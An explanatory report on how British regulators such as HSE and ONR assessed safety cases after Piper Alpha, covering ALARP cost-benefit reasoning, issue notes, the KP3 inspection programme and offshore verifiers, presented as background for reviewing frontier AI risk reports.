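# How regulators have reviewed safety cases offshore, in nuclear power and in military aviation, and what follows for frontier AI

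## What a safety case is and what a reviewer can check

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as an oil platform, a nuclear reactor or an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company responsible for the system writes the case, and an independent reviewer, usually a regulator, decides whether the argument is good enough. British regulators have reviewed safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Companies that train the most capable AI models now publish risk reports that do a similar job, and many of the questions about how outsiders should check those reports first came up in the offshore and nuclear industries.

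Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, wrote a widely used definition in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He held that a safety case must present a clear, thorough and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular ...". He included "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, and "context" because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place, even an ordinary house-brick. So a safety case written for an offshore platform does not cover that platform after someone connects a new pipeline to it.

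The safety case approach began with nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts how a fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. Under the 1965 Act every nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*). Onshore chemical plants had to produce similar "safety reports" from 1984. The offshore industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 men died. It completed the change in November 1995, according to Baily (1996), *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Over roughly the same years the Ministry of Defence added safety case requirements to its own standards for ships, software and aircraft, including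 the Nimrod.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, expect every submission to have the three parts set out in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022). The claims are the objectives that the company believes it has to meet. The evidence is raw information such as test results, inspection records and calculations. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and it is the part that tends to be missing. Kelly had reviewed cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident) but almost no explanation of how they related to safety, and concluded that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case.

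An invented example shows how the parts of a safety case fit together for one hazard, a gas leak in a platform's compressor area. The top claim is that the operator has cut the risk to people on board as far as the law requires. The argument is that a leak kills people only if several things go wrong in sequence, and that the operator has put a barrier against each one. The steps below follow the order of priority in *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates offshore safety. HSE expects the operator to try first to eliminate the hazard by design.

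| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The pipework holds the gas at any pressure it will meet | Design calculations, wall-thickness inspections |
| Detect | Detectors raise the alarm before a dangerous cloud builds up | Model of how gas spreads, detector test records |
| Control | Shutdown valves close and limit how much gas escapes | Timed valve tests |
| Mitigate | A blast wall protects the living quarters while people reach the lifeboats | Explosion model, wall strength calculation, drill times |

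The rows can depend on each other, even if each looks sound by itself. Suppose the engineers sized the blast wall for the amount of gas that escapes when the valves close. If a valve sticks open, more gas escapes and the wall calculation no longer applies. HSE asks operators to consider this sequence, a gas release followed by a failure to isolate the leaking equipment. A power failure that disabled both the detectors and the valves would be worse. The argument has to cover these dependencies, because adding more test records to the right-hand column would not.

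### Goal-setting rules and the duty holder

In the example, the operator chose the detectors, the valves and the wall. British safety law mostly leaves such choices to the operator. Goal-setting regulation states the required result and leaves the company to show how it will achieve it, while prescriptive regulation states the measures themselves. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A goal-setting rule requires the owner to stop people falling over the edge, by whatever means, while a prescriptive rule requires the owner to put up a rail one metre high.

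Penny and Eaton object to prescriptive rules partly because they worked for Britain's aviation regulator. If an owner puts up the required rail and someone still falls, they argue, people blame whoever wrote the rule, even though the owner is legally responsible. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they fit new designs badly and may stop companies from adopting newer engineering practices.

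Prescriptive rules have sometimes worked well. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, recalls a 1965 British rule that barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device. Many people credited the rule, and the inspectors who enforced it, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Power presses are familiar machines, and the ways they injure people are well known. The case for goal-setting is much stronger where each installation is nearly unique, or where the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules for it.

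The duty holder, the company or person legally responsible for the installation, must produce the safety case. The practical reason, according to Wilkinson, is that only the operator knows the installation in enough depth and a regulator can never be there all the time. The duty holder remains responsible for the case even if it hires consultants to write it. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, says the regulator expects the duty holder to understand the case's assumptions and limits, to be able to act on work that others produced, and to disclose where it used artificial intelligence to draft or analyse anything significant for safety.

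Goal-setting makes the reviewer's job harder, because an inspector can check a one-metre rail with a tape measure but has to judge whether an argument about gas clouds is sound. Wilkinson points out that some prescription returns once the regulator accepts the case. The operator is then bound by rules it wrote itself, and commits an offence if it runs the installation in any other way.

### What acceptance means

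An offshore installation may not operate until HSE has accepted its safety case. It is easy to read that as a certificate of safety, and HSE's own instructions to its inspectors rule the reading out. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe", according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. It means that the document contains the information the law requires and a reasoned case for health and safety. The operator has to "demonstrate" various things, but HSE takes the word to mean "show" rather than "prove", and tells inspectors to use professional judgement in preference to extensive scrutiny. (Newer regulations replaced the 2005 ones in most British waters in 2015.)

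Inspectors still have grounds for refusing a case. Under the same instructions, a demonstration is deficient if the management system is unlikely to keep the company within the law, if the audit arrangements are unlikely to work, if gaps in the search for hazards undermine the decisions that rest on it, or if the company could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. These are demanding tests of the argument, but inspectors apply them only to the document. HSE states, "No verification is involved." The inspector takes the facts as the operator gives them, which is why HSE treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious contravention.

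Wilkinson describes a looser practice across the British industries that use safety cases. Inspectors might do a great deal of checking on site before accepting the case for a new installation, but for others they left most of the checking until after acceptance. The two accounts are compatible, because the first concerns the basis for accepting a case and Wilkinson's concerns what inspectors do before and after that decision. But someone who hears only that the regulator has accepted a case cannot tell how much of it anyone has checked against the installation itself.

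### How safe is safe enough

The legal standard behind most British safety cases is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects any measure that costs more than it is worth, but ALARP can require one that costs several times what it is worth. HSE gives two extreme examples: spending £1m to spare five people bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is plainly proportionate.

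Usually nobody needs to do the calculation, because inspectors can compare the company's measures with established good practice. The calculation matters when the hazard is large, or when the technology is new and there is little good practice to follow.

Take an illustrative platform with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people. A £5m measure would halve that chance over the 20 years the platform has left. The reduction is 0.0005 a year, so the measure saves

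0.0005 × 10 lives × 20 years = 0.1 expected lives.

At £2m a life that is worth £0.2m, and the cost is 25 times the benefit. The £2m is a round number. The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial. Here is the same sum with both values, and with an accident ten times as likely:

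| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected lives saved | Cost ÷ benefit at £2m a life | Cost ÷ benefit at HSE's current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

According to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what ratio counts as gross, and HSE has no formula. Inspectors have therefore worked with rules of thumb. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note to inspectors of hazardous installations, since withdrawn, put the ratio at 1 or 2 for risks that are already low and at 10 or more for risks on the edge of being intolerable. For offshore work HSE regarded 6 as the minimum. The operator can probably decline to spend the £5m if the ratio is 22, which is above all of these, but probably has to spend it if the ratio is 2.2, which is well below 6.

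So the answer depends mainly on the operator's 1 in 1,000 estimate of the accident's likelihood, and a reviewer has to test that estimate. If the accident is 3.7 times as likely as that, the ratio falls from 22 to 6. In the withdrawn note, HSE warned that estimates of accident frequency can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The other inputs matter far less. Discounting future safety benefits at the effective 1.5% a year that HSE describes would raise the ratio from 22 to between 25 and 26.

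The frequency can be wrong simply because the failure data come from different equipment. Wilkinson observes that engineers have plenty of failure data on valves in general, but that it is unclear how well the data apply to the very large, individually made shutdown valves on platforms and at gas terminals. An analyst who uses the general figure can cite a respectable source for it, but the figure may not fit these valves.

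To guard against this, HSE wants duty holders to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, particularly when they are using the calculation to justify not taking a safety measure. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, or let one override good practice. Wilkinson describes a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters, where a numerical risk assessment had "shown" that no changes were necessary. Experienced engineers disagreed, and eventually the blast walls and pipeline supports were strengthened and the platform got an automatic system for venting the gas.

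### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with a safety case on the desk can ask four different things about it:

1. Is the document complete?
2. Does the conclusion follow?
3. Is the evidence true?
4. Does the real system match the description?

Completeness is hard to check because nothing in the document points to a hazard that was left out. Dallas regards omissions as often the most serious shortcomings, and advises inspectors to work out what a submission should cover before reading much of it. An inspector who starts by reading will tend to consider the same hazards the company did. In the gas example, the table doesn't mention a crane dropping its load on the pipework, so a reviewer should ask about it.

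Checking whether the conclusion follows takes reasoning, and a competent reviewer can do much of it without leaving the office. The reviewer can find, for example, that the blast wall works only if the valves close, or that a modest change in one assumption reverses the result of a cost-benefit calculation.

To find out whether the evidence is true, the reviewer has to look beyond the document to the test records and the sources of the failure data. There is never time to do this for everything, so Dallas recommends what inspectors call a "deep thin slice", in which the reviewer chooses a narrow part of the case and follows its claims through several layers of references to whatever they ultimately rest on. Careless work in one slice usually means careless work elsewhere. If the company offers a spoken assurance on a point central to the case, the inspector should insist on evidence.

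Even if every test record is genuine, the platform may have changed since the tests. A valve that passed in March may have seized by October. Someone therefore has to inspect the platform to check that it matches its description. Wilkinson reports that inspectors who did so quite often found a mismatch. Some well-run installations had submitted poor cases that did not do them justice, and some poor installations had cases that made conditions look rather better than they were.

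## How the offshore regulator assessed the first safety cases

Inspectors from Britain's Department of Energy went aboard Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, in June 1987 and June 1988. On 6 July 1988 the platform exploded and burned, and 167 men died. The public inquiry that led to the offshore safety case had to ask why the inspectors had found so little wrong with the platform.

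### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

According to the inquiry's findings, reported by Vielvoye (1990), the disaster began when one of the platform's two condensate pumps stopped during the night shift. Condensate is a light flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas. The crew tried to start the other pump, which was out of service for maintenance. They didn't know that an earlier shift had removed a safety valve from that pump's pipework, or that the plate covering the gap was not leak-tight. Condensate escaped and exploded, and the blast knocked out the main power supply and the control room.

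The fire pumps had been left on manual, a practice unique to Piper Alpha when divers were in the water. Even if the pumps had started, scale would have blocked many of the spray heads. Paterson (2011) reports in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas through pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, which fed the fire. Many of the crew were in the accommodation block, where nobody organised an escape. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* attributes 109 of the deaths to smoke inhalation.

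Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who ran the inquiry, published his report in November 1990. He blamed the operator, Occidental, for failures in its permit-to-work system, which used written authorisations to stop one job on a platform from endangering another. Because the system failed, the night shift did not know about the missing valve. The same system had failed in an earlier accident, which the Department of Energy had investigated and for which a court had fined Occidental.

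Cullen was just as critical of the department. He called its inspections of Piper Alpha "superficial to the point of being little use" (quoted in Vielvoye) and said they had missed clear-cut deficiencies that were easy to find. This was partly because the department had too few inspectors. In Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, the opposition's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, claimed that it had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two figures are for different years and probably for different jobs.

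Cullen objected mainly to the method of inspection, so adding inspectors would not have met his objection. Visiting a platform and sampling its equipment may reveal a corroded valve, but it is a poor way to find out whether one shift reliably tells the next what it has taken apart. Cullen therefore wanted the operator to analyse its own hazards and show that its management could control them. The regulator would then "probe the adequacy of the assessments", as Wakeham put it in Hansard (1991), audit the company's monitoring and test the results. Paterson adds that Cullen thought detailed rules encouraged companies to aim at compliance, and that such rules were poorly suited to dangers arising from how components interact.

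Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety to HSE, which already enforced goal-setting law onshore. Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had chosen HSE only "on balance" and had found no evidence of the energy department putting production before safety. The department did have a potential conflict of interest, because it also issued the licences to explore and produce, and in 1980 two dissenting members of a government committee had warned that it and the industry might have "shared values". There was also a simpler, administrative argument for the move, because four bodies shared the regulation of offshore safety. Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA PROPOSES SINGLE REGULATORY ENTITY* reports that the operators' own association had asked the inquiry for a single regulator.

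### A case that the regulator had to accept

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. HSE set up an Offshore Safety Division in April 1991, and ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992. The Regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit a case for every existing installation, and HSE then had two years to assess them. From 30 November 1995, operating an installation without an accepted case would be a crime.

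Each case had to show that the company's management system was adequate to keep it within the law and that the company had arrangements for auditing that system. The case also had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that the company had met the ALARP standard. Companies had to resubmit their cases every three years until 2005, when HSE dropped the requirement after concluding that each round of resubmissions achieved less than the one before.

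Critics complained that offshore safety cases needed formal acceptance when the safety reports that onshore chemical plants sent to HSE did not. Tony Barrell, the division's head, answered in *CONTROL OF MAJOR HAZARDS OFFSHORE* that the onshore reports only had to give information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. He argued that it would make little sense to demand a demonstration without deciding whether it had succeeded. He also argued that people who work on isolated platforms, where accidents escalate quickly, deserve the extra assurance.

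The government funded the reviewers before the safety cases arrived. Barrell reported that the offshore safety budget would rise from £13m in 1990/91 to £35m in 1994/95. The division started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. It was aiming for about 400 staff by April 1994.

### From submission to decision

Companies and HSE first practised on trial cases, which six operators volunteered before the law required any. Shell offered Cormorant A, possibly the most complex platform in the British North Sea, because it thought a case for that platform would serve as a model for the rest. When the required cases came in, HSE and the industry agreed on 61 "exemplars", including at least one from each operator, for early assessment. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994), the aim was to give operators feedback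 they could use in their other cases and HSE practice on a range of types.

Barrell told the journal that many of the safety cases had clerical errors, with pages or whole sections missing or out of order, and that some had not been approved by any company representative. He thought this might indicate how those companies ran the rest of their business, though he stressed the word "may".

HSE had settled the procedure with the industry's trade associations in a written memorandum. A case went through it like this:

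1. One case manager at HSE took charge of the case, and assessors examined it.
2. Assessors with a concern normally raised it informally with the company.
3. If a formal record was needed, HSE sent an Issue Note, to which the company had to reply.
4. The case manager recommended acceptance or refusal in the light of the replies.
5. The division's senior managers decided, and wrote to both the company and representatives of the workforce.
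6. After a refusal, the company could discuss the reasons with the division's director of operations. It could also ask for a review by HSE's director general and two deputies, at which the installation's safety representatives could give their views.

Issue Notes had four levels. A Level 1 note raised an issue the company had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and a Level 2 note raised one that might prevent acceptance. HSE used Level 3 notes to ask for information and Level 4 notes to confirm progress, for example that it had finished a stage of the assessment.

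Barrell promised that HSE would never reject a case without first giving the company a chance to resolve the problem through this correspondence. A refusal could therefore come only after a long exchange, and would surprise no one. Any appeal would also have stayed inside HSE, so no outsider would have ruled on whether the division was too strict or too lenient.

### What the assessors found

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives the most detailed account of the results. HSE was evaluating its own work, but it published figures that allow some checking. The figures run to 31 March 1995, eight months before the deadline.

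| Existing installations, to 31 March 1995 | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety cases received | 216 |
| Assessments planned for completion by this date | 118 |
| Assessments completed | 92 |
| Cases accepted | 89 |
| Level 1 Issue Notes sent (resolved) | 13 (12) |
| Level 2 Issue Notes sent (resolved) | 575 (533) |
| Enforcement notices arising from assessment | 1 |
| Company appeals against refusal | 0 |

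HSE was well behind its plan, with 26 fewer assessments completed than it had intended. It counted assessments as completed even when it had raised a Level 1 concern and was waiting for the company's decision. Yet by the deadline HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations, as Baily, an HSE inspector, reported the following year. About 136 of those acceptances came in the last eight months, or 17 a month, compared with fewer than six a month in the first sixteen months after the cases came in. Many decisions therefore fell close to a date that HSE could not move, but this doesn't prove that assessors rushed, since they had presumably done much of the work on the later cases before March.

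The 588 notes at the two serious levels come to about six for each completed assessment, or fewer if some concerned cases still in progress. This count understates how much assessors and companies argued. The number of serious notes fell significantly after May 1994, when HSE changed how it used them. HSE had also adopted a policy of talking to the company before writing, so a concern settled in conversation would not be counted.

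HSE also looked at what had come of the notes in a limited number of cases:

- About 10% led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems.
- About 45% led the company to clarify its demonstration.
- About 45% ended with the company supplying extra information.

If the same proportions held for all 588 notes, about 60 of them changed something on an installation or in the way a company ran it, and the rest improved only the document. A clearer document helps reviewers find flaws in the argument, but it does not by itself make anyone safer.

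The changes cost from about £10,000 to about £8m each. HSE gives a dozen examples, though in some of them the company had promised the work but not yet done it. On one floating production platform, HSE raised a concern that the moorings could fail catastrophically, and the operator replaced six mooring lines. On a drilling rig, HSE asked the owner to justify its assumption that people could reach the lifeboats at the stern during a fire, which many of the crew on Piper Alpha had been unable to do. The owner agreed to add heat protection along the routes from the refuge where the crew would gather.

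In the most drastic outcome, the owner of another drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE had objected that the owner had not shown that the risks to people on board were tolerable, and that it was not committed to upgrading the rig.

Two other rigs had equipment for separating gas from drilling fluid that failed to meet British standards, which an inspector could have found with a rule book. Finding the problem on another rig took more than a rule book, because its owner had made fundamental errors in its quantitative risk assessment, the calculation of how often accidents would happen and how many people they would kill. The owner had to redo much of the analysis and resubmit parts of the safety case.

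By comparing so many safety cases, HSE also found gaps across the industry. For example, fire and gas detection lacked meaningful performance standards. An operator can claim that its detectors will raise the alarm in time, but without a standard for how quickly they must respond to a given amount of gas, neither the operator nor the reviewer can say what test result would disprove the claim. HSE had similar doubts about the models companies used to estimate the risk of ships colliding with installations.

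### Why HSE refused no case

HSE formally refused none of the 225 cases. The procedure would produce roughly this result even if it worked well, because HSE told companies what was wrong and gave them time to fix it before making a decision. A Level 1 note was in effect a conditional refusal, and by March 1995 HSE regarded 12 of the 13 as resolved. The rig's withdrawal was in effect a refusal too. According to Baily, HSE accepted many cases only after the company had committed to a major programme of improvements, sometimes after considerable discussion.

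There are also reasons to doubt that HSE could have refused a case. After the deadline, refusing one for a working platform would have meant shutting the platform down and losing its production. HSE used the number of acceptances as a principal measure of whether it and the industry were making the new system work, so each refusal would have counted against HSE's own performance as well as the company's.

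Baily explains that operators did not have time to finish all the necessary improvements before the deadline, so HSE accepted many safety cases on the basis of programmes for completing the work later. These improvement programmes can also be criticised, because in some cases the unfinished work included analysis as well as hardware, so HSE was accepting incomplete arguments on a promise to complete them. By August 1996 operators were already reconsidering some of the promised measures and proposing alternatives.

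Charles Woolfson, a researcher on regulation at the University of Glasgow, took the harshest view. He argued that the industry had effectively vetoed successive sets of offshore regulations in negotiations with the regulator, and cited confidential correspondence in which the operators' association and government officials drew up lists of rules to remove. This evidence concerns how the rules were made and the political climate in which HSE worked. It does not show that HSE accepted any particular safety case without proper scrutiny, and the £8m changes suggest that HSE had not given up.

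HSE seems to have relied on negotiation backed by a real threat, at least up to a point. It could get companies to spend millions, and it could drive out a rig whose owner would not upgrade. But a drilling rig can find work in another country's waters, while a fixed platform can earn money only at its own oil field. HSE's published examples for fixed platforms include extra fire protection brought forward by up to a year and a riser (the pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform) that the operator would modify or replace. None of them involves an operator that flatly refused an expensive change on a producing platform. There is no sign that HSE ever faced such an operator, which would have tested whether it was willing to refuse a safety case.

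### Designs that arrived too late to change

Reviewers have the most influence before construction begins. The Regulations therefore required a separate safety case at the design stage for new installations, and Barrell had said that the submission dates should leave time for discussion "before irrevocable decisions are taken". BP submitted the first such case, for its Andrew field, and the plan was to deal with HSE's concerns before construction to avoid costly modifications.

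HSE had received 13 design cases by 31 March 1995 and complained that some had come too late for its assessment to have a significant effect on the project. This was partly because several projects were already well advanced when the requirement took effect. The other cause is harder to fix. A design gains detail as the project goes on, so a company that waits until it can give a detailed account will submit late, while one that submits early gives the reviewer less to examine. HSE took no enforcement action over possible breaches and planned to discuss with the industry how much detail HSE needed. It also expected the problem to grow, because companies were adopting "fast track" project management and might soon be buying installations off the shelf.

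### Changes made before the regulator read anything

Counting Issue Notes leaves out anything a company fixed before it submitted its case. A company that knows an outsider will probe its case has a reason to do the analysis thoroughly and to propose its own improvements. HSE argued that this indirect effect of review might be at least as great as the direct one, but admitted that it could not easily measure it.

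A team at Amerada Hess, one of the six volunteers, examined 36 ways in which oil or gas might escape on a floating production vessel, and studied what would happen if a crane dropped its load. They concluded that dropped loads threatened the vessel only if they landed on the flexible pipes carrying oil up from the seabed. The company changed the routes along which cranes carried loads, improved its loading procedures and put fire protection on the separators, which split oil from gas and water.

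Shell's figures suggest that preparing a safety case could lead to much more change than the regulator's review did. Shell had to write 29 cases, each 300 to 400 pages long and costing £1m to £1.5m. The company told Oil & Gas Journal that the work it identified while preparing them would cost an average of about £20m per installation. The most expensive single change that HSE listed as prompted by its assessors cost less than half as much, though the comparison is rough because Shell's average covers all the work on an installation.

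The spending across the industry points the same way. Researchers at Aberdeen University, working for HSE, estimated that the Safety Case Regulations had cost companies between £1.2bn and £1.4bn by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast of £1.2bn to £2bn. If all 216 cases had cost as much to write as Shell's did, the documents would account for between £216m and £324m, or at most about a quarter of the total. Most of the money must have gone on something other than writing, and much of it on physical changes to installations. (HSE set against this cost an estimated cut of about 70% in the risk of death on 13 installations, once they had finished the planned work.)

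It is much harder to say how much of this the prospect of review caused. Preparing a safety case may reveal hazards that a responsible company would fix even without a regulator's review. Companies had also begun spending on safety long before the Regulations existed. By November 1991 they had checked the position of 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them, partly because of separate rules that the government brought in soon after the disaster. Safety work following Piper Alpha and the Cullen report cost £2.3bn to £2.6bn from 1988 to the end of 1995, and the companies told the Aberdeen researchers that they found it difficult to say how much of that was due to the safety case. But companies did some of the early work in anticipation of the new rules, because the inquiry had discussed safety cases in public.

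HSE intended to return to these questions in a full evaluation in 1996, with another year of cost data and more risk estimates. AUPEC's study for HSE, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime*, appeared in 1999.

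## Offshore checks after acceptance

HSE accepted the first safety cases largely on facts the operators supplied. Acceptance therefore did not show whether the pumps, doors and valves on a platform worked as described, or whether they would still work ten years later. In many places they deteriorated. Powell (2008), who was head of HSE's Offshore Division, explains in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that low oil prices in the 1990s led companies to cut offshore staff and maintenance, while many platforms were reaching or passing the age they were designed for. In 2002 two people died as a direct result of equipment in poor condition. In 2004 the division began a three-year programme of inspections to find out how badly equipment had deteriorated.

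### Key Programme 3

The programme, known as KP3, covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders, or about 40% of the installations in British waters according to Hansard (2009). Inspectors concentrated on safety-critical elements, the parts whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one.

HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes how inspectors scored each topic by colour. Each team had two specialists, usually from different disciplines, and a regulatory inspector. They worked through standard templates in the company's offices and on the installation.

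| Colour | Meaning | What HSE did |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Breach of the law or major failing | Considered enforcement |
| Amber | Isolated failure or incomplete system | Wrote to the company |
| Green | In order | Nothing further |
| White | Not tested, or no evidence | – |

A central committee then read the reports and gave each platform one overall colour per topic, so that HSE could compare platforms that different teams had visited.

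Offshore Technology reports that 58% of the installations scored red or amber for the physical state of the plant. It puts the reds at 16% but doesn't make clear whether that is 16% of all the installations or of the 58%, so there were between about 9 and 16 reds. Amber covers a wide range of faults, so 58% is not the share of platforms that were about to have an accident. Powell reports that the main structures and the main equipment holding oil and gas were in reasonable order, while valves and other secondary parts were deteriorating. Standards of maintenance management varied a great deal, even between platforms of the same company, and neither platform age nor company size explained the differences.

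The worst results were for equipment needed only in an emergency. Energy Voice reported that only half of the deluge equipment, which sprays water over a fire, passed a test. When discussing mobile drilling rigs, Powell also singled out the doors and ventilation of temporary refuges, where the crew shelter from fire and smoke until they can leave. The rigs did better than other installations on most topics but no better at maintaining their safety-critical elements. He pointed out that all of these problems were known from Piper Alpha.

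Powell suggests several reasons why the rigs were otherwise in better condition. Owners can sell rigs, so they have a financial reason to maintain them, and the oil companies that hire rigs audit them before and during the hire. A fixed platform has no resale market and no customer to inspect it. It also produces continuously, which leaves fewer chances to stop for maintenance.

Oil & Gas UK, the industry's trade association, accepted that the findings called for strong action but denied that the installations were unsafe. Its safety director, Chris Allen, argued that if they had been, HSE would have had a duty to shut them down. This is a weak defence, because a platform with a broken deluge system can run normally for years if there is no fire. HSE had also served 18 formal notices over the condition of equipment between March 2005 and October 2007, on companies including Shell, BP and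 Total. Some ordered improvements and others prohibited an activity.

The published report named no companies. Judith Hackitt, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, said HSE would "name and shame" if necessary (Izundu's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (2007)). HSE released results for individual operators and installations in March 2008, after a freedom of information request (HSE's *Offshore Industry* (2008)).

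### Fire dampers that should have worked 99% of the time

KP3 inspectors graded the condition of equipment and did not set out to compare each platform with its safety case. But HSE published enough to make that comparison for fire dampers, the shutters in ventilation ducts that close to keep fire and smoke out of the refuge. According to HSE's *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006), many safety cases gave the dampers an availability of about 99%, and the estimated risk to the crew depended on that figure. During KP3, tests of 17 refuge ventilation systems found serious defects in eight and minor defects in another five. Most of the failings were dampers that did not operate as designed.

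Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. Suppose each system had ten dampers that all had to close, and each damper closed 99% of the time, independently of the others. About one system in ten would then fail a test, and the chance of eight or more failures among 17 systems would be about 1 in 13,000. The comparison is rough, since a serious defect may be something other than a damper that fails to close, but the probability is low enough that the conclusion still holds.

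An operator could have genuine test records and still not know about the problem. Some tests consisted of sending the damper a signal from the control room, which shows that the damper moves but bypasses the detector that has to trigger it in a real fire. HSE wanted operators to apply smoke or gas to a detector and check that the damper closed. In several recent cases the detectors in the air intake had taken minutes to detect gas, when the dampers needed to close within seconds. Damper hinges also corrode, and HSE thought three months between tests was too long unless the operator had years of data to justify it.

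Powell found similar weaknesses across safety-critical elements. Companies often had performance standards that nobody could measure, or used one standard on all their platforms even though the equipment differed. A measurable standard would state, for example, the longest time a valve may take to close. HSE's assessors had complained about the lack of meaningful standards for fire and gas detection when they read the first safety cases, so this kind of gap had persisted for about a decade in accepted cases.

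Powell traced the poor maintenance to what senior managers could measure. They knew fairly well what a platform earned, and financial analysts gave them cost comparisons that pushed spending down year after year, but nobody produced a similar figure for the extra risk of running with a corroded damper. Many companies' monitoring also focused more on everyday injuries, which are a poor guide to the danger of an explosion.

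### The 2009 follow-up

In July 2008, on the 20th anniversary of Piper Alpha, the government commissioned a review of progress (HSE's *KP3 Review*). The review appeared a year later and found that companies had dealt with all the red ratings. Inspectors saw companies replacing old plant, repairing structures and repainting, though much of the work was unfinished.

Some of the old problems remained. Energy Voice's account of the review reports that inspectors still found faults in safety-critical systems, including refuge equipment, and that nobody could effectively measure whether some of these systems met their performance standards. The industry still had about 60 significant oil or gas leaks a year. Major and significant leaks had fallen until 2005–06, then stopped falling for two years. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that companies had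 also not effectively consulted the workforce's elected safety representatives about safety cases.

KP3 therefore got results, at least for the most serious faults, from companies whose safety cases HSE had already accepted. The operator of a platform whose case HSE accepted in 1995 would have had to resubmit it two or three times by the end of KP3. But inspections can also miss such faults. According to Hansard (2003), the inspection of Piper Alpha in June 1988 had missed the poorly maintained deluge system. KP3 inspectors went aboard with a list of specific systems to examine and templates for recording whether each one passed its test.

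### Verifiers hired by the operator

HSE cannot be on every platform, so an outside firm, the verifier, also checks the equipment. Potter and Holroyd (2017), in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification*, trace the arrangement to 1971, when Britain began to require certificates of fitness after the drilling rig Sea Gem sank. The government appointed six certifying authorities and audited them, while the operators chose which one to use and paid for it. In 1996 verification by an "independent competent person" replaced the certificates. It works like this:

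1. The duty holder lists its safety-critical elements, starting from the major accidents described in the safety case.
2. It sets a performance standard for each one, and maintains and tests the equipment.
3. The verifier audits whether each element is suitable and remains so, and reports its findings.
4. The duty holder responds. If the verifier is still not satisfied, it can issue a letter of reservation, which could oblige the duty holder to resubmit its safety case to the regulator.

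The duty holder still appoints the verifier, and the 1996 change also made it responsible for the verifier's competence. In 2017 the four main verifiers of working installations were all former certifying authorities. A verifier might go easy on a client that can replace it, but the published criticism is mostly that companies did not use what verifiers told them. The 2009 review criticised the industry for wasting the verifiers' "intelligence and professionalism" and for failing to spread lessons from their work within companies.

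HSE commissioned a study of whether verification was better than the old certificates. The researchers wanted to estimate what would have happened if certification had continued, and to compare costs and benefits. They found too little cost data and could not separate the effect of verification from everything else that had changed, according to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*. They relied instead on interviews, which produced a subjective comparison and some recommendations. The decline of so much equipment after 1996 counts against verification, but it doesn't show whether the verifiers missed the faults or reported them to companies that did nothing.

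Verification also depends on having the right list of equipment, because a verifier can confirm that every item on the list works while the list omits the item that matters on that installation. Potter and Holroyd, who both worked for HSE, found that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date link between the accidents in the safety case and the equipment they were checking. They cite the rig Interocean 2 as a case where a generic analysis missed the real danger. The rig sank under tow after cargo shifted and sheared off deck vents that led into a very large central space. Its stability calculations had assumed the kind of damage a ship would cause in a collision.

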